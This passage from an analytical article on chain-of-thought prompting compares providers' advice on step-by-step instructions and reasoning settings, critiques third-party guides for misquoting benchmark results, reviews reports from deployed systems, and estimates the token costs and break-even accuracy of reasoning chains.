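OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to describe the result they want and leave out step-by-step guidance on the process "unless the exact path matters". This mainly concerns steps the developer prescribes, such as inspecting one record, then another, then comparing every field. OpenAI says older prompts often spelled out the process because earlier models needed more help, and that with GPT-5.5 the extra detail can add noise or make answers mechanical. In Basmov and colleagues' collection, prescribed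 steps were more common than requests to reason, so this advice may affect more existing prompts than the warning about "think step by step".

A developer sometimes has good reason to prescribe the steps a model follows. If the law requires a lender to check a customer's identity before discussing an account, the order of the steps is part of the task. The advice concerns steps that developers add only in the hope of a better answer.

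OpenAI also advises developers on the reasoning setting, and its advice is cautious even though it charges by the token. For GPT-5.5, the company recommends starting at the medium setting and suggests no reasoning for simple, urgent jobs such as classification or quick lookups. It advises developers to choose a higher setting only when their own tests show a measurable gain. It warns that more effort can lead to overthinking and worse output when instructions conflict or the model has no clear stopping point.

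By November 2026, OpenAI's advice for its newest models no longer included a recommendation for or against asking the model to think step by step. The prompting section of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instead covers when the model should ask questions, how it writes, how it delegates work and how much it tests its code. Developers can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of effort for that model, from low to max.

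A developer who uses GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol can't measure what the built-in reasoning adds, because neither model has a direct-answering mode to compare it with. The nearest test is to compare low reasoning effort with higher settings, or to run a different model with its reasoning off.

Neptune Prompts' *Reasoning / Extended Thinking Model Prompting Guide & Templates* (2026) similarly advises users of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini that reasoning models plan for themselves and don't need to be told how to think. The guide is weak evidence of what either company recommends, because it is a second-hand summary and lists Anthropic's documentation among its sources but none from Google.

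### Guides that promise more

Guides from other companies can be much more enthusiastic. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Najoom, the chief executive of Gaper.io, writes that the technique is "no longer optional for production AI systems". Gaper.io hires out engineers who build such systems, and the guide includes an advertisement for them.

Najoom supports the claim by writing that Wei and colleagues raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding "Let's think step by step." Kojima and colleagues measured those accuracies, and they did so on MultiArith. On GSM8K they measured a gain of 30.3 points, about half of the 61.0 that Najoom reports.

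The mistake also hides how much the gain varied. Accuracy improved most on MultiArith, one of six arithmetic benchmarks in Kojima and colleagues' study. It rose by less than four points on SingleEq and SVAMP, and fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on AddSub. A reader who sees only the misquoted figure could easily expect an enormous gain on any arithmetic problem.

The main example in Najoom's guide is deciding whether a customer's message should go to a human agent. The prompt lists five steps, from identifying the issue to giving a classification with a confidence level. Sorting messages involves few dependent steps, so there is little theoretical reason to expect a large benefit. The guide reports accuracy of 92% to 95% with chain-of-thought prompting and 78% to 84% with other approaches, but names no study, model or dataset. The lower range also covers both ordinary prompts and keyword-search systems,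 so it can't serve as a baseline for direct answering.

Najoom is also too pessimistic in writing that models with fewer than 13 billion parameters get minimal benefit from the technique. That was a fair description of small models in 2022, but Kurtulush's newer models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gained 68.0 and 59.9 points on GSM8K.

Further down the guide, Najoom gives better advice, acknowledging that explicit requests for steps can be redundant or counterproductive on models that already reason, and recommending testing both approaches on the task at hand. This is hard to reconcile with calling the technique compulsory. Najoom argues for that claim partly on the grounds that every major provider now builds reasoning into its models, which if anything makes the instruction less necessary.

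Some developers don't have to write the instruction themselves. neolabhq's *Thought-Based Reasoning Techniques for LLMs* is a "skill", a file of instructions that a developer can install for an AI agent. Its reference table lists an accuracy gain of 20% to 60% from asking for steps without worked examples. Najoom's figure for the same technique is 10% to 15%. In the experiments by Sprague and colleagues, the average gain was 27.6 points on mathematics and 0.9 on commonsense questions, so no single range could be right for every task. A file that developers install in the expectation of a stated gain is close to the "plug-and-play" module that Zhao and colleagues warned about.

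These guides give some developers bad advice. It is unknown how many follow it without testing, but a modest share of the prompts in public code use chain-of-thought, which suggests that many developers don't follow it at all.

### Reports from working systems

The providers' pages include several results from practical work, but no good live comparison. Such a comparison would run the same system on real requests with and without the instruction to reason step by step, and report accuracy, delay and cost.

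The closest is an internal OpenAI test of GPT-4.1 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. OpenAI found that asking the model to plan explicitly raised the pass rate by 4%. The task resembles work that developers give to models, but OpenAI doesn't make clear whether 4% means percentage points or a relative increase, and it reports neither the number of flips nor the added cost. Combining the planning instruction with two others, to keep going until the problem was solved and to look things up instead of guessing, brought a larger improvement of close to 20%.

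In another version of *Using GPT-6*, which also covers GPT-5.6, OpenAI later reported that shorter prompts raised coding agents' scores by roughly 10% to 15% in internal tests and cut costs by 33% to 67%. These prompts had fewer repeated instructions and examples and simpler tool descriptions, so the result doesn't show what happens when a developer removes a request for step-by-step reasoning. Developers could test that with the procedure OpenAI recommends, which is to remove one group of instructions at a time and rerun the same tests.

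Customer reports in OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* compare models rather than prompts. SafetyKit, which reviews online products for legal and other risks, reports that accuracy on its hardest image-classification tasks rose from 50% to 88% when it switched from GPT-4o to the reasoning model o1, with no new instructions or other changes to its system. Blue J, a tax research company, reports results four times as good after the same switch. OpenAI chose these examples to promote its models and gives no sample sizes, response times or costs for them.

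These reports don't show whether a gain on test questions from telling a model to reason step by step would hold for real users. A live system may catch some wrong answers with its own checks, which would make the instruction less useful. It may also reject or cut off long responses, which would make the instruction harmful even if the reasoning was sound. Some users will also give up during a longer wait, which accuracy scores don't measure.

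A company could measure most of this without exposing customers to an untested prompt. It could answer each customer request with the current prompt, run the untested one on the same request in the background, and have people grade a sample of the paired answers without knowing which prompt produced each. Only the effect of delay on users would require a trial in which some customers wait longer.

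### What the steps cost

Developers can easily estimate the direct cost of a chain from token prices. In September 2026, CometAPI, which resells access to models, listed OpenAI's standard prices for GPT-6 Astra as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. LLM Reference gives the same prices. CometAPI listed a cheaper Sol model, which can run with its reasoning off, at $4 and $20.

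Suppose a company sorts 100,000 customer messages a month. Each prompt, including the message, has 800 tokens. A direct answer takes 10 tokens, and a chain with its answer takes 500, about the average length of GPT-4.1's chains in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. In this example, GPT-6 Astra uses 500 tokens of built-in reasoning, billed at the output price. The calculation leaves out discounts and the few extra input tokens for the instruction to reason step by step.

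| Model and method | Output tokens per message | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Sol, direct answering | 10 | $340 |
| Sol, chain-of-thought prompting | 500 | $1,320 |
| Astra, built-in reasoning | 510 | $3,350 |
| Astra, built-in reasoning and a second chain in the reply | 1,000 | $5,800 |

For the Sol model, the chain makes each message almost four times as expensive. With 8,000 input tokens instead of 800, it would raise the cost by only about 30%. Najoom's estimate that token costs double or triple can therefore be much too low or much too high, depending on the length of the prompt. At 100 tokens per second, the chain also adds about five seconds to each answer, which is at the low end of the delays the Wharton report measured for ordinary models.

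As the last row shows, a redundant "think step by step" could cost the company an extra $2,450 a month if it makes Astra write out a second set of steps in its reply.

Whether the chain is worth its price depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose correcting each wrongly sorted message takes $5 of staff time. On the Sol model, the chain adds just under one cent per message, so it pays for itself if it raises accuracy by more than about 0.2 percentage points. No ordinary test could detect a gain that small. If 10% of answers flip, a test would need about 200,000 questions to detect it, according to the formula for paired comparisons.

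A practical test can still detect a loss large enough to matter. If chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, as it did in the MedGemma experiment, the company would have 5,700 more mistakes to correct each month. Correcting them at $5 each would cost $28,500, about 29 times as much as the extra tokens.
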